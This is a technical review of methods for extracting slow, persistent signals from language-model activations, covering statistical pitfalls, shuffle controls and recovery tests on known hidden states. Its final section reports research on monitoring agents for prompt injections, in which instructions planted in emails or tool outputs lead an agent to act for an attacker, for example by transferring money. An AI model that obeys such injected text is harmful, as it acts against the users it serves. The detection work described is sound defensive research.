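More generally, when a process is stationary, the covariance between two times depends only on the lag between them, and the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are approximately sine and cosine waves. If the process is smooth, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues and come first. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein show that the components are still wave-shaped for a signal that drifts back towards its mean, although the leading ones account for less of the variance.

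Shinn called these waves "phantom oscillations" in a 2023 paper on neuroscience data. In a commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) point out that methods like PCA optimise particular statistical features of the data, which may not match the most intuitive explanation.

Changing the window length distinguishes a phantom oscillation from a real one. If the analyst shortens the texts from 1,000 tokens to 500, the leading component of a phantom still completes half a cycle, so its period halves, whereas a real oscillation with a period of 100 tokens keeps that period.

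The same caution applies to the smooth spiral that Song and Zhong found in the position vectors of several language models. The smoothness is informative because average activations at neighbouring positions need not be similar, but the spiral shape adds little, since PCA would produce a similar figure for many smooth paths through a high-dimensional space.

### Nonsense correlations

If a slow output reappears on new texts, the analyst may want to know whether it tracks a label, such as "this passage is legal text". For slow signals, the usual p-value for the correlation between output and label is badly wrong. In 1926 the statistician Udny Yule asked why unrelated time series so often correlate, and called these "nonsense correlations".

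Two signals that drift slowly will each spend long stretches above or below their means. They have few chances to disagree, so in any one sample the stretches may line up, or line up in reverse. With 10,000 tokens, a standard test treats correlations beyond ±0.02 as significant at the 5% level. If both signals have $\lambda = 0.99$, the correlation between unrelated signals typically lies about 0.1 from zero:

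| Autocorrelation of both signals at lag 1 | Effective observations in 10,000 tokens | Unrelated pairs declared significant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 6,000 | 13% |
| 0.9 | 1,050 | 53% |
| 0.95 | 510 | 66% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 84% |

*History-dependence shapes causal inference of brain-behaviour relationships* (2024) also notes that the false-positive rate depends on how strongly each series depends on its own past. Using more text doesn't lower the false-positive rate. With a million tokens, the typical nonsense correlation is ten times smaller, but so is the significance threshold, and the rate stays at 84%.

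Ernst, Shepp and Wyner showed in 2017 that the correlation between two independent continuous random walks has a standard deviation of about 0.49 however long the record, so a longer recording does not bring the correlation closer to zero. *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (2026) studies the same problem for rank correlations, which use only the order of the values. Ranking does not solve it, because the ranks of a slowly drifting series also drift slowly.

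Neuroscientists often face this problem because many recordings drift during an experiment. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, tested several remedies on simulated data. In one simulation, the firing rates of 10 cells over 200 trials consisted of pink noise plus smooth steps at random times. The rates were independent of the simulated behaviour, so any correlation with it was nonsense. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical analysis of real recordings by Guido Meijer, who found that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with cryptocurrency prices. Correcting for the number of neurons did not solve the problem, because the error is in each individual test.

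Searching through many outputs makes large chance correlations more likely. With 31 independent slow outputs (the number of slow directions in the Gemma experiment), a slow label unrelated to any of them, and $\lambda = 0.99$ for every signal, the strongest correlation over 10,000 tokens will typically be about 0.23. The standard test puts that 23 standard errors from zero.

A probe is even more prone to artefacts, because it can combine all the coordinates. Suppose someone labels 50 documents "A" or "B" by tossing a coin, then trains a probe on a random half of the tokens and tests it on the other half. With 768 coordinates, some set of weights gives the right label for the average activation of every document. Both halves contain tokens from every document, so the probe can score far above 50% by recognising the documents. Its accuracy on these "held-out" tokens is therefore not evidence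 that the activations encode the label.

### Tests that allow for slow signals

The simplest remedy is to split the data by document, so that no text appears in both training and testing. The coin-toss probe's accuracy then falls back to 50%. Web pages from the same site need to go in the same half, since a shared template can cause the same problem as a shared document.

The significance test should also count documents rather than tokens. Suppose a label is constant within each document and the test set has 10 documents of 1,000 tokens. A probe that classifies 8 documents correctly may be right on 8,000 tokens, but guessing each document's label by coin toss would get at least 8 right 5.5% of the time.

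For a label that changes within a text, shifting the label sequence against the activations gives a fair comparison, because both series keep their own slowness and only the alignment changes. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (Harris, 2020) compares the unshifted score with the scores at all shifts from $-N$ to $N$. If one series is stationary and the two are independent, the unshifted score is among the top $m$ with probability at most $m/(N+1)$. With $N = 99$, an unshifted score among the top 5 of 199 is significant at the 5% level.

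The guarantee covers only false positives. *A Spectral Boundary for Independence Learnability* (2026) points out that the test may still miss a real dependence, even as the data grow. For example, if the topic changes every 1,000 tokens, shifting the topic labels by 50 tokens leaves most of them unchanged, so the shifted scores are nearly as high as the real one. Shifts need to be longer than the label's timescale, and a label that never changes within a text can't be tested this way.

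Swapping labels between texts solves that problem and also controls for position. Web pages tend to end with a copyright notice, so a label for legal text will correlate with any signal that tracks position. Labels taken from other pages also tend to mark legal text near the end, so the real score has to exceed what position alone would give. Shifting the labels would remove this pattern, and a signal that only tracks position could then appear to track content.

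Harris got the best results with the pseudosession method, which requires one of the signals to be randomly generated. The analyst generates many more sequences from the same random process and checks whether the real one matches the data better than they do. Natural text has no such process, but an analyst can create one by joining passages on randomly chosen subjects, switching at random points. New random sequences of subjects then show how high the score can get by chance.

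The same logic applies to permuting whole blocks when the label is constant within each block. For example, a text of eight equal-length passages, four botanical and four legal, allows 70 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014, even if each passage has 10,000 tokens. Six passages, three of each kind, allow 20 assignments and a smallest p-value of 0.05.

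The number of shuffles limits how small a p-value can be. If $m$ of $M$ shuffled scores equal or exceed the real one, the p-value is $(m+1)/(M+1)$, so a threshold of 0.001 requires at least 999 shuffles. *INTENSE* (2026) used that threshold on simulated brain recordings with 500 neural signals and 20 behavioural variables, where 500 of the 10,000 pairs had a real link. A correct test should select nine or ten of the other 9,500 by chance, on average. Because both kinds of signal were slow, standard tests found spurious correlations that looked highly significant.

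### What each control keeps and destroys

The same reasoning applies to slowness. A shuffle control destroys one property of the data and keeps the rest. If the slowness disappears, the properties that remain cannot explain it. The table lists six controls and the explanation each can rule out when the real activations are clearly slower than the control or match the label better.

| Control | Keeps | Destroys | Explanation it can rule out |
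|---|---|---|---|
| Token shuffle: put each text's activations in random order | The text's mean activation and covariances | All order, including trends with position | The mix of tokens in the text, or overfitting, produces the slowness |
| Sentence shuffle: reorder a text's sentences and rerun the network | Word order within sentences, subject, vocabulary | Progression from one sentence to the next | Grammar and a constant subject are enough |
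| Splicing: join sentences from different documents and rerun the network | Word order within sentences, position in the sequence | Shared subject, author and format | Grammar, position or smoothing by the method is enough |
| Phase-randomised surrogate: a random signal with the same spectrum | Autocorrelation at every lag | Jumps, and their timing relative to the text | Any equally slow signal would match the label as well |
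| Untrained network: random weights, same text | The text and the architecture | Everything learned in training | The architecture's own averaging produces the slowness |
| Raw token embeddings: the vectors before the first layer | Repetition of words | Everything computed from context | Repeated words are enough |

Whether the analyst refits the weights on the control data matters as much as the choice of control. Applying the original weights to shuffled activations shows whether the output's slowness depends on the order of the activations. Only repeating the whole analysis on the shuffled activations, including the fit, detects overfitting, because it shows how slow an output the method produces from data with no slow signal.

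A token shuffle cannot rule out position as an explanation, because it destroys position trends along with everything else that depends on order. The drop from 17 tokens to 1 in the Gemma experiment could therefore occur even if the directions partly track position. Splicing avoids this problem because the sentences still occupy positions 1 to 1,000. A position trend would survive splicing, so it cannot explain the faster decay that Luo and colleagues measured in spliced text.

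Shuffling a text's sentences helps to separate held states from live variables, because it preserves the subject of a botany article, for example, but not the state of a proof.

To make a phase-randomised surrogate, the analyst writes a signal as a sum of waves, gives each wave a random starting point and adds the waves up again. This preserves the strength of each wave and therefore the autocorrelation (if the end of the text is treated as joined to its beginning). Because a surrogate is exactly as slow as the original, it can't show whether the slowness is real, but it can show whether the signal matches a label better than slowness alone would explain. For example, if a topic signal jumps from −1 to +1 at token 201, a surrogate will usually lack the jump and will rarely match the labels as well as the signal did. Adding the same random shifts to the waves of every coordinate also preserves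 the covariances between coordinates.

The untrained network is a demanding control because attention averages over earlier tokens even with random weights. Skrill and Norman-Haignere's untrained network weights earlier words equally, which amounts to a running mean. For pure noise, the running means at tokens 100 and 200 have a correlation of 0.71. This component may be small in the layer as a whole, but whitening would scale it up to the same variance as every other component.

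The autocorrelation of the raw embeddings shows how much of the slowness is already in the text. Cagnetta and Acevedo prove that if all tokens had perpendicular embeddings of equal length, this autocorrelation would depend only on how often two tokens a lag apart are the same, beyond what their frequencies predict. If tokens 50 positions apart match in 2.5% of cases and chance predicts 2%, the autocorrelation is $0.005/0.98$, or about 0.005. A deep layer will easily exceed that. A running average of the embeddings over the last 50 tokens would be a harder baseline, because it already contains most of the topic information in a word count. A deep layer that does no better than this average may have computed only a tally of recent words.

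## Do the methods recover a slow state that is known in advance?

To test whether a method recovers the right state, researchers build a system whose slow state they know, hide that state among fast signals, and compare the method's output with it. Controls such as shuffling can show that a slow output is not an artefact, but they can't show that it is the state the analyst was looking for. The oldest tests use simulated time series. In newer ones, researchers train a transformer on text generated by an artificial process.

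### A driving force hidden in chaos

In another 2003 paper, *Estimating Driving Forces of Nonstationary Time Series with Slow Feature Analysis*, Wiskott simulated two chaotic systems, the tent map and the logistic map, which compute each value from the one before. He varied one parameter of each map slowly. SFA recovered the parameter's course from the chaotic series alone, accurately except for a constant offset and a scale factor.

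A close relative of the logistic map shows why this can work. Let $v_{t+1} = a_t - v_t^2$, where $a_t$ drifts slowly around 1.9. If $a$ stays at 1.9 and the series starts at 0.5, it continues 1.65, −0.82, 1.22, 0.40 and looks like noise. We can't compute $a_t$ from a single value, but we can from two successive values, because $a_t = v_{t+1} + v_t^2$. If SFA receives pairs of successive values, with their squares and their product as extra coordinates, $a_t$ is a weighted sum of the coordinates. Wiskott and Sejnowski's example uses the same drifting parabola in another form.

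Konen and Koch (2009), in *How slow is slow?*, found that SFA can also return something slower than the driving force. Suppose the force oscillates with an amplitude that slowly swells and fades, $d_t = e_t\cos(\omega t)$. If the input includes the value a quarter of a cycle earlier, $d_{t-q}$, then $d_t^2 + d_{t-q}^2$ is approximately $e_t^2$, which changes more slowly than $d_t$. They found that SFA switched between the two results depending on the length of the input window, the predictability of the series and the base frequency of the force. Both results are correct by SFA's criterion. In a transcript where two speakers alternate, the slowest output may likewise distinguish dialogue from prose and ignore who is speaking.

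### Predicting ahead through a bottleneck

In SFA the analyst chooses the nonlinear functions in advance, whereas a time-lagged autoencoder learns them. Its encoder, a neural network, compresses the measurement at time $t$ into a few numbers, and a decoder uses these to predict the measurement at time $t+\tau$. Training minimises the squared prediction error, $\|x_{t+\tau} - D(E(x_t))\|^2$. Wehmeyer and Noé (2017), in *Time-lagged autoencoders*, showed that with linear networks and whitened data the method finds the same subspace as VAMP, and as TICA if the process is also stationary and reversible.

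Wehmeyer and Noé then tested the nonlinear version on a simulated system with two hidden states, each of which emitted noisy points in a plane. They added the square root of one coordinate to the other, which bends the two clouds so that no straight line separates them. They reduced the data to one number per time step with the autoencoder, TICA and PCA, and repeated the analysis 100 times with different splits of the data.

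The autoencoder's output followed the hidden state closely and separated the two states. TICA's output was blurred, and PCA's did not seem to separate them at all. Wehmeyer and Noé also used each output to build a model of the transitions and estimate the timescale of switching. The autoencoder's estimate was nearly right even at short lags. TICA's estimate rose slowly towards the true value and was still well below it when the lag exceeded that value.

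The autoencoder had an advantage in this comparison because it is nonlinear, whereas TICA and PCA worked on the raw coordinates. The result therefore shows that a linear projection of those coordinates was inadequate, but not that predicting ahead is a better objective than slowness. Wehmeyer and Noé measured only the prediction error on held-out data. They computed the correlation with the hidden state on the training and validation data together.

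### When a large fast signal wins

Chen, Sidky and Ferguson (2019), in *Capabilities and Limitations of Time-lagged Autoencoders for Slow Mode Discovery*, examined the objective itself. Suppose the data consist of two independent coordinates with variances $\sigma_i^2$ and autocorrelations $\rho_i$ at the chosen lag, and the bottleneck can hold one number. If a linear autoencoder keeps coordinate $i$, its smallest possible error is

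$$\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - \sigma_i^2\rho_i^2.$$

The autoencoder therefore keeps the coordinate with the larger $\sigma_i^2\rho_i^2$, which need not be the slower one. For example, keeping a slow signal with variance 1 and autocorrelation 0.95 reduces the error by 0.90, while keeping a fast signal with variance 25 and autocorrelation 0.2 reduces it by 1.00, so the autoencoder learns the fast signal. Whitening gives both signals variance 1, which changes the reductions to 0.90 and 0.04, so the autoencoder learns the slow signal instead.

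Whitening does not solve the problem for nonlinear autoencoders. Chen and colleagues showed this with a particle that moves in two ring-shaped valleys, one inside the other, separated by a barrier. Crossing between the rings is the slowest process, with a timescale of about 105,000 steps, compared with about 4,700 for travelling around a ring. They trained an autoencoder with a one-number bottleneck on whitened coordinates from a simulation of 5 million steps. It mostly learned the particle's angle around the ring, which changes faster than the ring it is in.

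Because the rings are symmetric about the same centre, the best guess of the particle's position is that centre, whether or not one knows which ring it is in. The ring therefore explains none of the variance in position, however long the particle stays in it, and no rescaling of the coordinates can change this. A network that maximised autocorrelation directly, as SFA and TICA do, found the ring.

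Linear SFA would also fail to recover which ring the particle is in, because no weighted sum of the coordinates reveals it. A similar state in a language model would change how strongly other signals vary without changing the average activation. Chen and colleagues also advise against using these autoencoders to find several slow signals at once. Nothing in the objective keeps the bottleneck values distinct, so each can become a mixture of signals.

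### Why the target is a belief

In these simulations, the measurements provide a good deal of information about the current hidden state. Text often provides less, because a single word rarely identifies the topic and a reader has to accumulate evidence. The most any network can compute about the hidden state from the text is a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given all the tokens so far.

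Suppose a text consists of the tokens "a" and "b". In regime A, two thirds of the tokens are "a", and in regime B one third are. At each token the regime switches with probability 0.01, so a regime lasts 100 tokens on average. An ideal observer knows these rules and sees only the tokens. Let $O$ be the observer's odds in favour of A, so $O = 25$ means 25 to 1. The observer first allows for a possible switch,

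$$O' = \frac{0.99\,O + 0.01}{0.01\,O + 0.99},$$

and then doubles $O'$ if the token is "a" or halves it if the token is "b", since each token is twice as likely in one regime as in the other.

When the odds are 25 to 1, allowing for a switch lowers them to 20 to 1, a loss of about a third of a doubling. A token in regime A raises the odds by about the same amount on average, because two tokens double the odds for every one that halves them. The odds therefore stay around 25 to 1 during a long stretch of A.

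Now let the regime switch to B, and suppose the tokens arrive in exactly the expected proportions, as b, b, a, b, b, a and so on. The first "b" lowers the odds from 25 to 20 and then to 10. The next one gives 4.5, and the "a" after it raises them to 8.7. Every third token from there on gives:

| Tokens since the switch | Odds for the old regime | Probability of the old regime |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 96% |
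| 3 | 8.7 | 90% |
| 6 | 3.8 | 79% |
| 9 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 12 | 0.91 | 48% |
| 15 | 0.49 | 33% |
| 18 | 0.28 | 22% |

The odds fall below even at the tenth token and stay there. An observer who reacted faster would make more mistakes at other times, because misleading runs also occur by chance. For example, three "b" tokens in a row within regime A lower the odds from 25 to about 2.

A test that compares a method's output with the true regime would therefore count an ideal readout as imperfect. To see by how much, code A as +1 and B as −1, and let $u_t$ be +1 for the token "a" and −1 for "b". The best linear estimate of the regime from all tokens so far is a Kalman filter,

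$$m_t = 0.929\,m_{t-1} + 0.157\,u_t,$$

and its correlation with the regime is 0.76. The current token alone has a correlation of 0.33. The exact calculation with odds does somewhat better than the filter, but it cannot reach 1.

The belief and the regime have the same autocorrelation, even though the belief changes at every token and the regime switches only about once every 100 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the expected value of the regime shrinks by a factor of 0.98 with each further step into the future, because the regime may switch. The expected value of the belief at each future step is the same, so $\rho(\tau) = 0.98^\tau$ for both, and both have an implied timescale of 49.5 tokens.

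### What SFA would make of a perfect layer

Suppose a layer has two coordinates, the estimate $m_t$ and the current token $u_t$. This is close to ideal, since one coordinate is already the belief, and the exact covariances follow from the filter. Linear SFA does not return $m_t$. It returns

$$m_t - 0.081\,u_t,$$

which has a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.990, higher than the 0.98 of the regime itself. Subtracting part of the newest token removes some of the small movement that each token causes. The correlation with the regime hardly changes and is still 0.76, but the implied timescale at lag 1 is about 100 tokens, twice the true one. At lag 10 it is 52 tokens and at lag 50 it is 50, so comparing lags exposes the error.

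Here again, the output is slower than the driver. This is consistent with the earlier result that no output can be slower than the slowest true mode, because that result concerns functions of a reversible system's current state, and this layer also contains a memory of past tokens. In this recovery test, SFA finds almost the right direction but gives a misleading timescale at the shortest lag.

### Belief states in trained transformers

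In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) tested whether small transformers contain anything like $m_t$. They trained the transformers to predict the next token of hidden Markov models, which, like the two-regime text, have hidden states that switch at random and emit tokens. A belief over three hidden states consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so one can draw it as a point in a triangle. For some processes, the possible beliefs form a fractal in the triangle. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the residual stream to the beliefs they had calculated, and the fractal appeared in the map's outputs.

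The training objective did not include hidden states, but a model needs the belief to predict well. In the two-regime text, for example, the probability that the next token is "a" depends directly on the probability of regime A. Because the encoding is linear, a weighted sum of the coordinates can recover the belief, so SFA and TICA do not need a nonlinear expansion.

Later work has used the linear probes mentioned earlier to look for belief states in large language models, and has studied how a transformer computes them. Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that attention performs a parallel, partial version of the update. A single layer cannot apply the update token by token, as the observer above did, so its representation differs from the exact beliefs in a way the architecture explains. Further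 layers refine the representation.

All of this work compares activations with beliefs that the researchers already knew. It therefore shows that a slow state can be present in linear form, which SFA and TICA require, but it doesn't show that either method would find that state unaided.

### An artificial language with a known hierarchy

Cagnetta and Acevedo come closer to testing slowness itself. They used the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial language with hidden variables on several timescales. Each sentence starts as a single root symbol. Fixed rules replace the root with a pair of symbols, then replace each of those with a pair, and so on for five rounds, which produces 32 tokens. Each level has 32 possible symbols, and each symbol can become any of eight pairs.

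No two symbols can produce the same pair, so a reader who has seen both members of a pair knows their parent, and the same holds further up the tree. Each hidden variable one level above the tokens covers 2 of them, and those at the next four levels cover 4, 8, 16 and 32. Unlike in the two-regime text, the belief about a variable becomes certain once its last token has appeared.

Cagnetta and Acevedo trained a five-layer transformer on 268 million sentences until its loss was very close to the theoretical minimum. They then measured the autocorrelation with position 31, the last position the network reads before predicting token 32, as the fixed reference.

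The shape of the autocorrelation can be predicted from the tree. To predict token 32, the network can replace earlier tokens with three hidden variables, which cover tokens 29–30, 25–28 and 17–24. Each variable becomes available at the last token it covers. If the network keeps it through position 31, that position shares it only with positions from that token onward. Counting back from position 31, the autocorrelation should therefore drop between lags 1 and 2, between 3 and 4, and between 7 and 8.

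In layer 4, the measured autocorrelation fell by a factor of 7 between lags 3 and 4 and by a factor of 13 between lags 7 and 8. To find out how much of the autocorrelation the tree's 63 symbols explain, Cagnetta and Acevedo regressed the activation at each position on all of them, hidden and visible. They then used the fitted codes at two positions to predict the autocorrelation, and compared the prediction with the measurement. Each regression uses one position at a time, so it contains no information about how two positions correlate.

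| Lag in layer 4 | Hidden variables shared with position 31 | Same variable at both positions | Different, correlated variables | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Those covering 2, 4 and 8 tokens | 66% | 4% | 30% |
| 2–3 | Those covering 4 and 8 tokens | 52–59% | 2–4% | 39–44% |
| 4–7 | The one covering 8 tokens | 86–95% | 1–7% | 4–9% |

Cagnetta and Acevedo report that all the codes in the regression together account for 55 to 95% of the autocorrelation. The three variables of the simple prediction alone account for 32 to 52% at lags 1 to 3, and 74 to 83% at lags 4 to 7. The residual is not necessarily noise, because it contains whatever is not a sum of single-variable codes, such as a code for a combination of two symbols.

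The slowest of the three variables accounts for most of the autocorrelation at lags 4 to 7 but only 1.3% of the variance at position 31, so PCA would be unlikely to single it out.

The variable that covers tokens 1–16 shows that a search for persistent signals can miss a slow state. Some predictions in the second half of the sentence depend on this variable, and the network makes them almost optimally. In layer 4 it accounts for 3 to 7.5% of the variance at positions 16 to 18 and again at 20 and 24, but it is undetectable at position 31. Attention can fetch a variable when a prediction needs it, so the network does not have to write it at every token. A method that ranks signals by autocorrelation would rank this variable far lower than its true timescale warrants.

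The last layer would also have been a poor place to look. The three persistent variables account for between 0.2 and 2.2% of its variance at position 31, and predictions of upcoming tokens account for much of the rest. The additive decomposition no longer works in that layer, and the autocorrelation at lag 1 is negative.

### How the steps appear during training

Cagnetta and Acevedo repeated the measurement at several points in training. The loss falls in stages separated by long plateaus, and the loss at each plateau matches that of a network that has learned the hierarchy up to a certain level and treats larger blocks as independent.

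Before training, the autocorrelation in every layer was positive and the same at all lags. It rose from 0.013 in layer 1 to 0.066 in layer 4. Attention with random weights produces this flat autocorrelation, which is why an untrained network is a useful control. Training removed nearly all of the flat component.

The steps then appeared at the shortest lags first. When the network had learned blocks of four tokens, only lag 1 stood out in layer 4. At the next stage, the step at lags 1 to 3 was nearly in place. One stage later, the step at lags 4 to 7 appeared, at 2 to 3.5 times its final height. Each step appeared one stage after the network learned the variable that produces it. Cagnetta and Acevedo suggest that the network starts to carry a variable once it is learning that variable's parent, because inferring the parent requires both of its children. They have not run the regression at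 intermediate stages to test this.

All these results come from one grammar and one training run. The artificial language is more orderly than natural text, since every variable begins and ends at a fixed position. The staircase is visible because the reference position is fixed, and pooling pairs from all positions would blur it.

Neither Shai and colleagues nor Cagnetta and Acevedo ran SFA or TICA on their transformers. A direct test would be to fit SFA to the activations without labels, then compare its slowest outputs with the 31 hidden symbols of each sentence. Using a language with regimes of random length would make the test more like natural text, because position would no longer determine when a state begins.

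### Spliced exam questions

When a language model reads natural text, its state is only partly known in advance, but an experimenter who joins passages on different subjects knows exactly where the subject changes. Luo and colleagues did this with questions from the MMLU exam benchmark in five subjects, ranging from abstract algebra to European history. They joined segments of equal length, labelled each token with the subject of its segment, and trained linear probes to predict the label. They tested the probes on source documents not used in training.

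In these probes, mentioned at the start, the slowest features of the Persistent SAE did nearly as well as features chosen with subject labels. Choosing with labels favoured features that responded more strongly to one subject than to the others.

Luo and colleagues also examined one spliced sequence in Gemma 2 2B, made of one sentence each on biology, physics, business ethics and politics. They subtracted the sequence's average and computed the cosine similarity between the states of the slow features at every pair of tokens. The average similarity was 0.57 higher for two tokens from the same sentence than for two from different sentences. The gap was 0.03 for the momentary activations of the same slow features, before the SAE averages them over time, and 0.14 for the high-level features of a Temporal SAE.

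The averaging therefore creates most of the block pattern. This can be legitimate, because averaging adds up weak evidence from many tokens, as the ideal observer does. But averaging also smooths noise, which makes nearby tokens look similar, and with segments this short, tokens from the same sentence are always near one another. Segments of several hundred tokens would separate the two effects, because noise that the SAE has averaged over ten or twenty tokens no longer looks similar a hundred tokens apart.

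The decay rates also imply that the extracted state lags behind a change of subject. The slowest feature Luo and colleagues list for Gemma, a cosmology feature, has $\lambda = 0.918$. After the subject changes, its old state halves in 8 tokens, and 12% remains at the end of a 25-token sentence on another subject.

The label also records the regime, meaning the current subject, rather than the belief a reader could form from the text so far. A new question may begin with "Which of the following", which contains no information about the subject, so some errors just after a splice are unavoidable. The analyst cannot calculate the ideal belief because nobody knows the exact process that generates exam questions. Plotting the probe's accuracy against the distance from the last splice would at least show how long the probe takes to recover, which a single accuracy for all tokens hides.

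### What a good test measures

The correlation between the output and the known state should be computed on sequences not used in the fit. When the process allows it, the output should also be compared with the ideal observer's belief, because no linear method can achieve a correlation above 0.76 with the regime in the two-regime text. If there are several slow states, canonical correlation finds the best match between combinations of the outputs and combinations of the states. It measures whether the method found the right subspace, not whether each output matches one state. For example, if topic and register are independent and have equal variance, the outputs "topic plus register" and "topic minus register" have canonical correlations of 1 with the two states, but each output correlates only 0.71 in magnitude with either state.

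The recovered timescale is a separate measure from the correlation, and it can be right when the correlation is poor. In another simulation, Wehmeyer and Noé placed four hidden states on a surface rolled up like a Swiss roll. An autoencoder with a one-number bottleneck recovered the reference timescales at all lags, although its output correlated poorly with the hidden states. The reverse can also happen. In the perfect layer above, the direction was nearly right, but the timescale at lag 1 was wrong by a factor of two. One should therefore report the timescale at several lags next to the true one.

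To measure the switch delay, one can align many switches and count the tokens until the average output is halfway between its old and new levels. About 9 tokens of this delay are unavoidable, since that is the delay of the ideal observer's filter $m_t$, and any further delay comes from the network or the method. If the method averages a clean signal with a decay factor $\lambda$, the output reaches the halfway point after $\ln 2/(-\ln\lambda)$ tokens, which is about 7 for $\lambda = 0.9$ and 69 for $\lambda = 0.99$, as with the Persistent SAE feature earlier. If switches are rare, the output can correlate highly with the true state even when the delay is long.

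Leakage is the share of the output's variance that comes from fast signals. When the signals are independent and known, one can measure it by regressing the output on all of them and adding up the shares of variance explained by the fast ones. In the two-signal layer, the first principal component has 92% leakage and the SFA output has none.

A regression on all signals together is safer than a separate probe for each one, because a probe can pick up a signal through others correlated with it. In the Random Hierarchy Model, parent and child symbols are correlated, so a probe for a parent recovers 11 to 23% of its variance wherever the activations encode its children. Early in a sentence, a probe can also succeed without any learned structure. After two tokens there are only 256 possible beginnings and the layer has 768 coordinates, so a probe can read every property of the beginning even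 from a layer with random weights.

Finally, a test should be repeated with new random seeds, including retraining the network when the claim is about networks in general. Wehmeyer and Noé report the median and the middle 68% of 100 repetitions, while Cagnetta and Acevedo use a single network. The five initialisations that Luo and colleagues compared gave nearly the same distribution of decay rates, but two SAEs can share a distribution and still contain different slow features. A direct comparison would run both SAEs on the same text and match each slow feature in one with its most correlated feature in the other. SFA and TICA have no random initialisation, so the equivalent is to fit the weights separately on two halves of the training texts and compute the canonical correlations between the two sets of slow outputs on held-out texts.

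## Does the network use the slow state that is extracted?

If a method recovers a known state from the activations, the activations contain that state, but later layers may not use it. To test whether they do, one has to change the state inside the network and see whether the output changes accordingly.

### Why a readable signal may have no effect

In the two-signal layer, $x_1 = s + 3f$ and $x_2 = f$. Suppose the later layers read only $x_2$. The weights $(1,-3)$ still extract the slow signal $s$ perfectly, but changing $s$ does not affect the output. More generally, suppose the later layers depend on the activation only through one weighted sum, $v^\top x$. If a signal is written along direction $a$, raising it by one unit changes this sum by $v^\top a$. In the example, $v = (0,1)$ and $a = (1,0)$, so $v^\top a = 0$ and $s$ has no effect.

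A transformer can easily carry state it no longer uses, because each layer adds to the residual stream and no layer has to erase what earlier layers wrote. If layer 5 uses the topic to decide whether "leaf" refers to a plant or a page, the topic may still be readable at layer 20, where nothing depends on it. Cagnetta and Acevedo removed persistent features and recomputed the autocorrelation, but they didn't run the rest of the model, so their result doesn't show whether the model uses those features.

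An intervention on the extracted state is convincing when it changes the output in the way the state's meaning predicts. For example, switching the topic signal from botany to law should make legal words more likely. The effect should also be larger than that of an equally large change in other directions, because almost any large change to an activation will produce different text. If adding the legal signal to a botany text makes legal words more likely, the later layers can respond to it, but showing that the network relies on the signal in a legal text requires removing it there and finding that legal words become less likely.

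### What the wrong direction leaves behind

Projecting the reading direction out of the two-signal layer leaves $(0.9s+3f,\ 0.3s+f)$. A later layer that reads the first coordinate still receives 90% of the topic signal, so its output hardly changes and the analyst may conclude that the network doesn't use the topic. A later layer that reads the second coordinate now receives some of the topic signal, which that coordinate didn't contain before, so the ablation can change the output of a network that never used the topic.

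Steering, which means adding a vector to the activations to influence the output, can mislead in the same way. If the later layers read only $x_2$, adding $(1,-3)$ lowers their input by 3. The output changes, and the analyst attributes the change to the topic when it came from the fast signal. Adding the writing direction $(1,0)$ has no effect, which is the correct result because these layers don't use the topic.

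The cleaner ablation, which subtracts $a\,(w^\top x)$, requires an accurate estimate of the writing direction $a$, and correlated signals distort that estimate. If topic and register have a correlation of 0.6, the estimate for topic equals topic's true writing direction plus 0.6 times register's. Removing the "legal" topic would then also make the text less formal.

### Detecting an injected instruction 350 tokens later

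An AI agent that reads a prompt injection in an email, web page or tool output may act on it hundreds of tokens later. Luo and colleagues tested whether the slow features of their Persistent SAE keep the injection detectable for that long. They used transcripts of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B doing banking, travel and office tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use simulated tools.

The comparison used transcripts without an injection and transcripts of failed attacks, in which the agent did not complete the attacker's action. Successful attacks were left out because they usually include an obvious act, such as a money transfer, which a monitor could flag without having noticed the injection. Keeping only failed attacks may not remove every such clue. In a failed attack, the agent may still start the attacker's task before stopping, or comment on the suspicious instruction, and either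 would make the later text differ from a harmless transcript.

The monitor was a separate model, Gemma 2 2B, which processed the transcripts. Luo and colleagues trained one probe on each kind of SAE feature and one on the raw activations of layer 12 to detect an injection from the last token of the untrusted text. They then tested each probe, without retraining, at distances of up to 350 tokens. The fast features and the features of ordinary SAEs detected injections best at the end of the untrusted text, but their accuracy fell towards chance with distance, while the slow features retained a clearer signal.

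Luo and colleagues suggest two sources for this signal, the decaying state carried forward from the injection and slow features that fire again later. The decay rates favour renewed firing, because the slowest feature they list for Gemma ($\lambda = 0.918$) keeps only 1.4% of its state after 50 tokens, and one with $\lambda = 0.99$ would keep 3% after 350. The probe's weights are fixed, so it cannot amplify the remaining state.

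The renewed firing could reflect either a trace of the injection in Gemma's activations or clues in the later text. Replacing the injected passage with harmless text, while leaving everything after it unchanged, would distinguish these explanations. Any signal that remained would have to come from the later text.

### What the steering test adds

To test whether the monitor uses the signal, Luo and colleagues cut each transcript at various distances after the untrusted text and appended a yes-or-no question about whether to flag it. They then changed the layer-12 activation at the question's last token. The steering vector was

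$$v = \sum_{j} \beta_j\, d_j,$$

where $\beta_j$ is the probe's weight for feature $j$, adjusted for the feature's scale, and $d_j$ is the feature's column in the decoder matrix. The sum covers the 128 features with the largest weights, positive or negative. They scaled the vector to 10% of the activation's length, added it in one run and subtracted it in another. The effect is half the difference between the two runs in the model's preference for "yes" over "no". For example, if the preference is 1.5 with the vector added and −0.5 with it subtracted, the effect is 1.

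The vector built from slow features had the largest and most consistently positive effect at all distances. Vectors from ordinary SAE features had small or negative effects. The later layers of the monitor can therefore respond to the directions the slow features write to.

The steering vector correctly combines the features' writing directions, but it weights them by the probe's reading weights. If two features had the activations $s + 3f$ and $f$, like the coordinates of the two-signal layer, a probe for $s$ would give them weights of 1 and −3. The steering vector would then include −3 times the second feature's writing direction, and that term could cause part of the vector's effect. Weighting each feature by how much its average activation rises in transcripts with an injection would avoid this problem.

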